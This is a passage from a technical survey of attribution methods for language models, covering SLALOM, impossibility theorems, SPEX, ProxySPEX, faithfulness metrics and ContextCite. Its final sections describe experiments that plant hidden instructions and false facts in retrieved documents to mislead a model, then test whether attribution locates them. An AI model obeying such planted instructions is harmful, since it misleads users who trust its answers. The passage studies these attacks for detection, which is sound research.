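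A long text containing only the word "perfect" would almost never occur in that training data, so the test mostly shows how transformers behave on unfamiliar input. But additive surrogates fitted to the generated data also failed to match the outputs of BERT and GPT-2.

### Two scores per token

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate called SLALOM that imitates the averaging. It gives each token a value v, which is the output the token would produce alone, and an importance s, which determines how much it counts beside other tokens:

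$$F(t)=\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

Suppose "perfect" has a value of 2, "the" has a value of 0.5, and "perfect" has nine times the weight of "the". SLALOM then gives "the perfect" a score of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85, and adding a second "perfect" raises the score only to 1.92. An additive model with the same values would give 2.5 and then 4.5. In a real film review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so other words outweighed it.

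A transformer can represent any SLALOM model exactly. In principle, a small number of runs is enough to recover the scores, one for each token alone and one for each other token paired with a reference token. That makes 99 runs for 50 different tokens. This method is numerically unstable, so the researchers instead fit the scores using thousands of very short texts, or thousands of copies of the original text with a few tokens removed.

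The fidelity test measured how well each explanation predicted the change in the model's output when up to ten random tokens were removed from a text. The version of SLALOM fitted to shortened copies of the text had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. LIME, SHAP and the other additive methods had similar errors, which may mean they had reached the limit of what one score per token can do.

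SLALOM lost its advantage over SHAP when only the order of the tokens mattered. In a standard test on film reviews, which measures how quickly the output changes as the highest-ranked tokens are added or removed, both methods averaged 0.032 across the three models. One number per word may be enough to rank words even if it cannot predict how much the output will change.

SLALOM cannot describe "not bad" either, because its output is a weighted average that always lies between the values of the individual tokens. If "not" alone scores 0.4 and "bad" alone scores 0.1, no importance scores can give the pair 0.7. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases or clauses. They tested it mainly on sentiment classifiers built from models released in 2018 and 2019, with only brief trials on larger models.

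### The same score for different behaviour

SLALOM's tests ask whether an explanation predicts the model's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether it can answer a practical question, such as whether a higher income would improve someone's chance of a loan. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline:

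$$\sum_j \phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

Here φ_j is the score of input j, and μ is the baseline, which may be a single neutral input or a dataset. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Even in a loan model whose only input is income, an attribution score may not show how a small change in income would affect the output. Suppose the applicant earns 50,000 and the baseline is an income of 20,000. Completeness then requires the score to equal the output at 50,000 minus the output at 20,000. If the output rises from 0.2 at 20,000 to 0.6 at 40,000 and then stays flat, income gets a score of +0.4, although earning another 1,000 would change nothing. If the output is instead 0.6 at 20,000, falls to 0.4 at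 40,000 and then rises steadily, passing 0.6 again at 50,000, income gets a score of zero, although another 1,000 would raise the output by 0.02.

The theorem generalises this. Someone has to decide from the scores alone which of two behaviours a model has near a given input, for instance whether its output rises or falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of deciding correctly in each of the two cases, for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

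$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof requires that the baseline includes inputs some distance from the one being explained, and that the models can bend as the two loan models do, which ordinary neural networks can. Under these conditions, one can always construct a model that combines any behaviour near the input with any score.

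The theorem describes the worst case, so SHAP may still be useful on some models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks, none of them a language model, on each of five small tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method to predict which direction to change an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple gradients, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

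Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials, which concluded that some entry criteria had no effect on the trial's result because their Shapley values were near zero. The theorem shows that this inference does not hold in general.

The theorem does not apply directly to deleting words, because it assumes inputs that can vary over a range, and a word is either present or absent. But the same mistake is possible. The Shapley value of "bad" in "not bad" is −0.05, which suggests that deleting the word would slightly raise the classifier's score. A single run of the classifier on "not" shows that the score would actually fall from 0.7 to 0.4.

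Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define the task and then query the model directly. They prove that for models whose output cannot change too abruptly, testing enough random variations of an input will reveal with near certainty whether the model is sensitive to it. One of their examples tests whether changing the pixels of a watermark by up to 5% can change a model's output by more than 1%. For ten pixels, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time and never give a false alarm. By the same formula, one pixel needs only five runs. The number of runs rises exponentially with the number of pixels because the pixels may matter only in combination.

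### Scoring groups of words

Combinations of words pose the same problem. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". A method with one score per word gives both "never" and "fails" a positive score, although neither word is positive by itself. SPEX can instead score the pair.

SPEX rewrites the model's score as a sum with one term for every possible group of words:

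$$f(m)=\sum_{k}(-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}F(k)$$

The mask m has a one for every word that is visible and a zero for every word that is hidden. The sum runs over all groups k, and ⟨m, k⟩ is the number of visible words in the group. Each term therefore changes sign whenever a word in its group appears or disappears. The numbers F(k) are called Fourier coefficients. For "not bad", the four scores give these coefficients:

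| Group | Coefficient | Term when both words are visible |
|---|---|---|
| No words (the average score) | 0.425 | +0.425 |
| "not" | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| "bad" | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.175 | +0.175 |

The last column adds up to 0.7. The pair has the largest coefficient apart from the average. A surrogate with one score per word cannot include the pair's coefficient, so it accounts for only about 35% of the variation in the four scores.

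A text of n words has 2ⁿ coefficients, far too many to calculate. SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero (sparsity) and that the large ones belong to small groups of words. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) measured interactions in language models and found that only a small fraction were large, which independently supports the sparsity assumption.

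SPEX finds the large coefficients by running the model on blocks of carefully chosen masks. Simple arithmetic on each block's results gives sums of many coefficients. Because most coefficients are negligible, many of these sums contain only one that matters. SPEX then repeats the block with certain words switched between visible and hidden. Each switch flips the sign of some coefficients but not others, and the pattern of signs identifies the group of words the coefficient belongs to. A few signs may be wrong, so SPEX decodes the pattern with an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found from the sums and searches again.

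The number of runs is about

$$C\,2^{b}\,t\,\log_2 n$$

where C is the number of independent sets of masks, b determines how many large coefficients SPEX can find, and t is roughly the size of the largest group it can identify. Kang and colleagues used C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, which came to 43,008 runs for texts of 974 to 1,992 words. This is a lot, but a text of 1,000 words has about 166 million groups of three, and earlier methods had to consider each of them. Those methods were limited to about 20 inputs, while SPEX can handle about 1,000.

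### How much the groups add

Kang and colleagues tested how well each explanation predicted a model's output when random parts of the text were hidden. They used DistilBERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer two sets of questions. DROP questions require operations such as counting or adding figures from a passage, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table gives the share of the variation in the output that each explanation predicted. A perfect prediction scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than guessing the average is negative.

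| Task | Units in the text | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 64–127 words | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

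Kang and colleagues report that, for large inputs, SPEX improves on methods with one score per unit by up to 20%. SHAP's negative numbers look worse than they are, because Shapley values have to add up to the score of the full text but don't have to predict the scores of other texts. For the longest reviews, SPEX needed 82 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words. But it missed 29% of the variation for those reviews and almost half on DROP.

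For one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that such annotations only list the marked items and do not record how they combine. Agreement with the annotations therefore confirms which items matter, but not that they interact.

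Kang and colleagues also studied a question that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, usually got wrong. They described a runaway trolley heading away from five people tied to the track, and asked whether it was true or false that "you should not pull the lever". The correct answer was "true", but the model chose "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle, where the trolley is heading towards the people.

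Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which warns that pulling the lever may strain someone who hasn't stretched. This sentence should make the correct answer easier, but when the researchers deleted it, accuracy rose to 20.8%, which supports the negative scores.

The units can also be parts of an image. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that accepts images and text, described a photograph as "A dog playing with a basketball". The researchers divided the photograph into 48 patches, blurred some of them and recorded the log-probability of that sentence. SHAP gave high scores to the patches showing the dog and the ball. Using SPEX, they found that the dog and ball together contributed much more than the sum of their separate effects. Different parts of the dog had negative interactions, because once one part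 is visible, another adds less. Kang and colleagues infer that the model understands that the dog is playing with the ball, but the results from one photograph show only that the sentence depends on seeing both objects, not how the model represents the relation between them.

### The same result with fewer runs

Tens of thousands of runs per explanation are too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number about tenfold in *ProxySPEX* by using another regularity. When a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups within it usually do too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one word or image patch at a time from each. On average, more than 80% of the resulting groups also had coefficients among the largest.

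ProxySPEX hides random words, runs the model and trains a set of decision trees to predict the results. Decision trees suit this structure because they build up combinations one condition at a time. The program then calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees, without running the language model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the prediction's accuracy. Including the time to fit the trees, the method was about three times as fast as SPEX with DistilBERT and five times as fast with a larger image model.

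Surrogates with one score per unit stopped improving as the number of runs grew, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. With the same number of runs, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than those surrogates. SPEX often did worse than the simpler surrogates at these run counts, so a method that models interactions can be worse than one that ignores them if it has too few runs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which skips the Fourier coefficients and computes interaction scores directly from the trees.

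ProxySPEX works less well when large groups matter but their subgroups don't. Its explanations are also harder to read than a text with a few highlighted words, because they can list 200 coefficients, many of them for groups of words. Both teams say better ways of displaying interactions are needed.

### When one score is enough

Ribeiro and colleagues claimed only that LIME is accurate close to the text it explains, and said explicitly that this local fidelity does not imply accuracy elsewhere. The proof by Leemann and colleagues rules out an additive description of a transformer's behaviour on all texts, but someone explaining one review only needs a description that holds for that review and slightly shortened copies of it. The SPEX tests don't refute the local claim either, because a random mask hides about half the text.

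However, the claim is less informative the closer the copies have to be to the original text. If each copy is missing only one word, an additive surrogate fits any model perfectly. For "not bad", it gives "not" 0.6 and "bad" 0.3, the drops in the model's score from deleting each word. These scores are correct for single deletions, but they predict −0.2 for the empty text, which the model scores at 0.5. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that, in the extreme case, an explanation can be perfectly faithful and contain no information beyond the prediction itself.

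The accuracy of additive scores depends largely on the text and the question. They work well when the parts of a text contribute separately, as sentences in an article often do. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) found that linear surrogates often predict the effect of removing whole sentences. Additive scores work badly when one word reverses the meaning of another, or when an answer requires several facts at once, as the HotpotQA results show.

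Scores for individual words or sentences can also mislead when a text repeats itself. Suppose an article gives the Moon's diameter in two places and a model copies it. Deleting either sentence alone doesn't change the answer, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Those scores correctly show that the answer doesn't depend on one particular sentence, but they wrongly suggest that the figure didn't come from the article. Testing that would require deleting both sentences. Shapley values would divide the credit between the two but would not show that either one is enough, whereas a negative interaction between them would.

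Users can check which situation they are in by measuring how well the surrogate fits the shortened copies. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested doing this and showing the figure with the explanation. Measuring the fit on copies that were not used to fit the surrogate is safer, as is hiding as many words at a time as the user's question involves. If the fit is poor, the individual scores are unreliable for that question, and users would do better to delete the suspected words or sentences together and see how the model's output changes.

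## How can anyone tell whether an attribution is correct?

Researchers can't look up how much each sentence of an article contributed to a model's answer, so they check attributions indirectly. For example, if an attribution method gives a sentence a high score, deleting that sentence should change the output a lot.

### Deleting the highest-scoring parts

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two standard measures in 2020. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, apply them to generated text. Let f(x) be the model's score for its original answer given the prompt x, and let T_k be the k parts of the prompt that an attribution method ranks highest:

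$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus T_k),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(T_k)$$

Here x∖T_k is the prompt without those parts, and f(T_k) is the score when only those parts remain. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important parts lowers the score a lot, and low sufficiency, because those parts alone nearly preserve the score.

Suppose a model gives the Moon's correct diameter with probability 0.9 when it has a whole article, 0.2 without the top-ranked sentence, and 0.85 with only that sentence. Comprehensiveness, the drop from removing the sentence, is 0.7, and sufficiency, the drop from keeping only that sentence, is 0.05. The attribution passes both tests because the first drop is large and the second is small. If the article repeats the figure elsewhere, a sentence can have a comprehensiveness of zero and still be enough to produce the answer.

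Some papers report the score that remains after deletion instead of the drop, so low comprehensiveness can be good or bad depending on the paper. Researchers also plot the change as they delete increasing amounts of text, as in MExGen's perturbation curves. Infidelity measures how well the attribution scores predict the effects of many random changes. The linear datamodeling score applies a similar idea to supplied documents. The most direct tests of training data attribution retrain the model without the chosen examples.

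### Inputs unlike any real text

Deleting two words from "The movie was bad" can leave "movie bad". Models see little text like this in training, so their output may change because of the broken grammar rather than the missing words. Replacing a token's embedding with zeros causes the same problem, since no word has an embedding of zeros.

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the altered text fluent. Their version of LIME makes 20 copies of a text, masks some words in each and has a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fill the gaps without changing the other words. Claude chooses words meant to preserve the classifier's label in half the copies and to change it in the other half. LIME then fits its linear surrogate as usual.

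The researchers tested this only on classifiers built from BERT, with 50 short texts for each of three tasks. They compared each method's ranking of words with the words people had marked as important. The table gives the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random ranking would score 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
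| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (paraphrases the whole text) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues argue that LIME does badly on ungrammatical sentences because breaking them further provides no signal. That would explain a score near 0.5, but not one as low as 0.255.

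### Agreement with people

These results measure plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues describe them as fidelity. The marked words show what people consider important, but a classifier may rely on something else. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, for example, relied on the header word "Posting". A correct explanation has to highlight that word, but it would score lower for doing so because a person looking for signs of atheism would not mark it.

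LIME-LLM's explanations may also match human markings because of Claude. The method prioritises masking words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and Claude then picks replacements that should change the label. Claude and human readers probably largely agree on which words express sentiment, so the explanation could match the human markings even if the BERT classifier relied on other words. Deletion tests on the classifier could help detect this, but the researchers chose to measure agreement with people instead.

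### How much text is left

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) leaves every token in place and adds random noise to its embedding. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that doesn't change the model's predicted next token. It then takes the smallest of these amounts, adds that much noise to one token at a time and scores each token by how far the prediction's probability falls. This disturbs the input less than deletion does, but a noisy embedding still doesn't correspond to any word.

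Unlike LIME-LLM, Noiser has been tested on text generation. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, which completed factual statements such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", predicted a related word after a distracting sentence, and continued Wikipedia texts by ten tokens. Noiser's average scores on the three tasks were 1.81, 5.07 and 5.58, against 0.59, 3.01 and 3.67 for the best of nine other methods. The scale is logarithmic, and a score of zero means the attributions are no better than random ones.

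These scores come from "soft" versions of the two standard measures. Soft sufficiency keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, while soft comprehensiveness removes each token with that probability. Both measure how far the model's next-token probabilities shift, and a higher result is better for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this procedure. A method that gives many tokens high scores keeps more of the text, so it can do well on soft sufficiency even if it ranks the tokens badly. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores did better on soft sufficiency than all six established methods in the comparison. Random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 18 words and 0.089 for Integrated Gradients,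 and 8 words and 0.032 for Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score s_i to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share π of the m tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.36 without changing their order. The researchers repeat the test with π from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve.

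This changed the ranking considerably. On film reviews, random scores now had the lowest soft sufficiency with both Llama and a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Value Zeroing, which had been last, came first with one model and second with the other. Across all five tasks, no method was clearly best on soft sufficiency. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own combination of gradients and attention, had the highest average soft comprehensiveness with both models.

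Even after the correction, some established methods scored below chance. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, random scores averaged 0.377 on soft comprehensiveness, slightly above three gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients at 0.366. In the main tests, most methods did better than random only when π was above about one half. Huang and Chan are unsure whether this is because the models need more context or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

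Noiser's evaluation did not control how much text each method kept or removed. Noiser's lead may therefore come partly from the size of its scores, not just from which tokens it ranks highest.

### When the model already knows the answer

A correct attribution can fail a test that deletes the source and checks whether the output changes. For example, a model that copies the Moon's diameter from an article may recall the figure when the article is deleted, so its output changes little.

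*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) reports results that may show this effect. Its method, ESCI, is for services that return only text. ESCI trains a network to give real pairs of prompts and answers a low number, called the energy, and mismatched pairs a high one. A second network then learns which prompt sentences keep the energy low for a chosen sentence of the answer. Training takes about 20,000 calls to the language model, but explaining a new prompt takes none. LIME used 1,000 calls per prompt in the same setting.

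In the deletion test, each model received facts about a person, one per sentence, and wrote a biography using only those facts. ESCI selected the facts behind one sentence of the biography. The model then wrote two new biographies, one from the selected facts alone and one from all the others. A separate model scored how strongly each new biography implied the original sentence, from 0 to 1.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average was 0.62 with only the selected facts and 0.51 without them. With Gemma-2-9B-It, the averages were 0.80 and 0.57. Removing the supposed source therefore often made only a modest difference. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to parametric knowledge, but they did not test that explanation. The remaining facts might also have implied the sentence, or ESCI might have missed one of the sentence's sources.

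The scoring adds another uncertainty because it considers only whether the new biography implies or contradicts the sentence, not whether it does neither. A biography that omits the claim can therefore get a middling score, so 0.51 doesn't mean that the claim survived in half the cases. Repeating the test with invented people would help, because a model cannot recall facts about someone who doesn't exist.

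### Methods that match the test

A method has an advantage if it optimises the quantity that the test measures. For example, if leave-one-out ranks sentences by how much the log-probability drops when each one is deleted, it will always come first in a test that deletes one sentence and measures that same drop. When Rezaee and colleagues compared ESCI with methods that use a model's probabilities or internals, they avoided this problem by checking only whether the new text implied the old sentence.

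Their comparison of text-only methods shows how much the choice of measure matters. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the table gives the result with only the selected facts minus the result without them, and higher values are better.

| Method | Implication | Similarity of meaning | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME, text-only version | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
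| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Looking for facts that share words with the sentence does worse than ESCI on implication but far better than every other method on log-probability. This is because log-probability measures how likely the original wording is, and a fact that contains the same words makes that wording more likely.

Tuning a method on the test has a similar effect. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses, based on the same measures they used to compare it with other methods, which weakens the evidence for its lead. They also ran ordinary tests that counted how often a classification changed as they deleted words or added them back. On average, Value Zeroing did best at deletion with Llama, and raw attention did best with Mistral. When they added words back, DeepLIFT and Saliency, two gradient methods, did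 best.

### Comparing recent methods

Three methods from 2026 for models that generate text one token at a time all report good results, each under its own tests. HETA, by Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, gives token i the score

$$A_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i)$$

M_i estimates how much information flows from the token to the prediction through the attention layers. S_i measures how sharply the prediction's log-probability curves as the token's embedding changes, which can reveal an effect even where the slope is zero. I_i is the change in the next-token probabilities when the token is masked. The weights β and γ are both 0.5.

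On a task with long-distance connections between words, HETA scored 9.9 on soft comprehensiveness with Llama-3.1-70B, and the next best method scored 1.55. The test did not control how much text each method removed, and HETA has some advantage because I_i already measures the effect of masking. The scale is also unclear, because some of the soft sufficiency scores in the same comparison are negative, which the usual definition does not allow.

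Pramanik and colleagues also joined unrelated stories to science passages and asked questions about the science. Their score was the share of the attribution that fell on important words in the science passage, minus the share that fell on the story. HETA's reported scores reach 5.10, although they should never exceed 1 because the attributions for each text add up to 1. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the important words, so this test measures plausibility too. One question was where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, and a model could answer "leaves" without reading the passage.

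Shilpika and colleagues compare the probability of an answer r given the full prompt p with its probability when token i is unknown:

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{P(r\mid p_{-i})}$$

Calculating the denominator involves trying every token in the vocabulary at that position and giving more weight to those that fit the rest of the prompt. This keeps most of the weight on natural text, but it takes many runs and can require hours of processor time.

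Researchers checked one attribution by changing the prompt. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had given a confused answer to a question about the launch of the Cassini space probe. Part of the word "Passage", which introduced the text, had a negative score, and the model assigned a higher probability to a token from "Sentence". When the researchers changed the word to "Sentence", the model clearly answered "1997". In a wider comparison, they report that their method was better than the others or close to them in most cases, but they tested only seven prompts and six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

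*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, LTP, that works backwards from the predicted token. LTP starts with the direction in the model's internal space that makes this token more likely, passes it back through a simplified, frozen copy of the network's calculations, and multiplies the result by each input embedding. This takes one forward and one backward pass, however many tokens there are.

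The test replaces embeddings with zeros and measures the probability the model still gives the correct next token. On questions about Wikipedia passages, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LTP scored 17.7 when the top tokens were missing (lower is better) and 92.5 when only they remained (higher is better). Averaging the model's attention weights gave 17.1 and 89.5, so LTP's overall advantage on these questions was small. It was much larger on film reviews, where the difference between the two scores was 30.2 for LTP and 11.9 for the next best method.

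LTP's scores estimate the effect of setting an embedding to zero, and the test also sets embeddings to zero. This similarity does not guarantee success, since Input×Gradient, an older method that also multiplies embeddings by a signal from the output, was barely better than random on factual statements.

| Method | What happens to removed tokens | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | Random masking according to their scores | Shift in next-token probabilities |
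| Probabilistic attribution | Replacement with other tokens | Change in the score of the original answer |
| LTP | Embeddings become zero | Probability of the correct next token |

These results cannot show which of the three methods is best, because no study compared its method with either of the other two. The studies also have few older methods in common. Only Integrated Gradients and attention rollout, which traces attention through the layers, appear in both the HETA and LTP comparisons. A fair ranking would require testing all three methods on the same models and texts, removing tokens in the same way and leaving the same amount of text.

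## Which parts of the supplied documents produced an answer?

A search assistant finds passages that look relevant to the user's question and adds them to a language model's prompt. The model then writes an answer, often with numbered citations. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. To trace a sentence of the answer to its source, a reader can follow its citation or use context attribution, which measures how much the sentence depended on each passage. The two can disagree because a passage can support a sentence that the model would have written without it.

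### How ContextCite works

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed at MIT, is essentially a version of LIME for supplied documents. The user picks a statement in the answer, such as one sentence. The program then makes shortened copies of the documents, removing each sentence with a probability of one half, and has the model calculate how likely the statement is with each copy. The question and the earlier part of the answer stay the same. Let f(v) be this probability for copy v, where v_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing. ContextCite fits a linear surrogate to the log-odds:

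$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i v_i$$

Log-odds suit a linear formula better than probabilities do, because they can take any value. The program fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. The weight w_i is the score of sentence i.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite used only 32 copies of the text with some sentences removed to find the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer. Removing both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so a linear surrogate was accurate here.

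Ordinary regression would need at least 98 measurements to find 98 weights. ContextCite needs fewer because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of copies required grows roughly with k log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total, so a much longer document needs only slightly more copies. With 32 copies, an attribution still takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, but the runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in the answer.

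### Two measures of accuracy

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores with two measures that other researchers have since adopted. The top-k log-probability drop is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. It compares the log-probability of the original text R before and after removing T_k, the k highest-scoring sentences, from the documents C, with the question Q unchanged:

$$\log P(R\mid C,Q)-\log P(R\mid C\setminus T_k,Q)$$

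The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random deletions instead. For each shortened copy, the scores of the remaining sentences add up to a prediction. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities:

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Bigl(\{f(v_j)\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \bigl\{\textstyle\sum_i w_i v_{ji}\bigr\}_{j=1}^{m}\Bigr)$$

The LDS is 1 if the scores put all m copies in the right order and about 0 if the scores are useless. A method can do well on the first measure by finding one decisive sentence, but a high LDS requires reasonable scores for all the sentences that matter.

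The tests used up to 1,000 examples each from a set of news summaries and two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, with Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a simple comparison of meaning. Leave-one-out also took more computation, because it needs one run per sentence and the articles in one of the question sets averaged 166 sentences. Attention weights came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, so a method that works well on one model may not work well on another. The LDS was lower when the researchers scored single words instead of sentences, possibly because words depend on one another more strongly.

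### Two documents with the same fact

Leave-one-out has a more basic problem than the computation it requires. It can miss sources that repeat each other, as it did with the article that gave the Moon's diameter twice. Suppose two documents state the same fact, and the model gives the correct answer with a probability of 0.9 if it has at least one of them and 0.1 if it has neither. Leave-one-out gives each document a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

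Shapley values avoid this by averaging each document's contribution over every order in which the documents can be added. The document added first raises the probability by 0.8, and the second adds nothing. Each document is first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.4, and the total is the full 0.8.

A linear surrogate fitted to the log-odds of all four combinations, without LASSO's penalty, also gives the documents equal positive scores, 2.2 each. Its predictions are less accurate, because the two documents interact:

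| Documents present | Actual probability | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.96 |

More repetition makes this worse. If eight documents state the fact, each gets a Shapley value of only 0.1. ContextCite may miss them all, because only one random copy in 256 lacks all eight documents, and a set of 32 copies has about a 12% chance of including one. If it doesn't, the answer's probability never changes and every score is zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected linear surrogates to have trouble with repeated information and suggest testing the surrogate on extra copies, but this would rarely help here because those copies would nearly always contain the fact too. Running the model once without any documents would reveal the problem.

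### Finding planted text

Researchers can test an attribution method by planting text that makes a model give a particular wrong answer, because they then know which text the method should identify. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents given to Llama-3-8B, and 91 of these attacks succeeded. The attribution method ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score in 90 of those 91.

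In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) made the test harder by planting the same kind of text five times. In one version, they added false facts to a collection from which a search program retrieved 50 passages per question. In the other, they hid instructions in documents that averaged about 11,000 words. Each method then identified five passages as the cause of the wrong answer. The table shows the share of these passages that contained planted text, and the time per answer on a server with four A100 processors. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

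| Method | False facts | Seconds | Hidden instructions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.11 | 1.7 | 0.06 | 8.8 |
| Asking the model | 0.74 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 32.5 | 0.17 | 192.1 |
| Each passage alone | 0.87 | 1.8 | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.82 | 152.2 | 0.68 | 455.9 |
| ContextCite | 0.83 | 179.5 | 0.72 | 410.7 |
| TracLLM | 0.89 | 144.2 | 0.94 | 403.7 |

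Leave-one-out did badly because deleting one planted text left four others in place, the same problem as in the two-document example. ContextCite used 500 shortened copies here, far more than usual, so that it would need about as much computation as TracLLM.

TracLLM saves time by scoring passages in groups. To find the five most important of 200 passages, it divides them into eight groups of 25 and scores each group, for example with Shapley values. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats the scoring and splitting until every group is a single passage. An ordinary Shapley value averages a passage's effect over the different orders in which passages can be added. But "Bob is taller than Charlie" helps a model conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie only if "Alice is taller than Bob" has already been added, so the orders in which "Bob is taller than Charlie"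 is added first dilute its score. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest 20% of the effects when it calculates Shapley values. It also runs the search with two simpler methods and gives each passage the highest of its three scores.

One of those simpler methods gives the model each passage alone and measures how likely the answer is. It took about a hundredth of the time TracLLM did, and it did almost as well because any one of the planted texts was enough to cause the wrong answer. It failed when the model needed two texts together. In one such test, one text stated Bob's favourite phrase and another contained an instruction to output that phrase. With GPT-4o-mini, the method found 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%.

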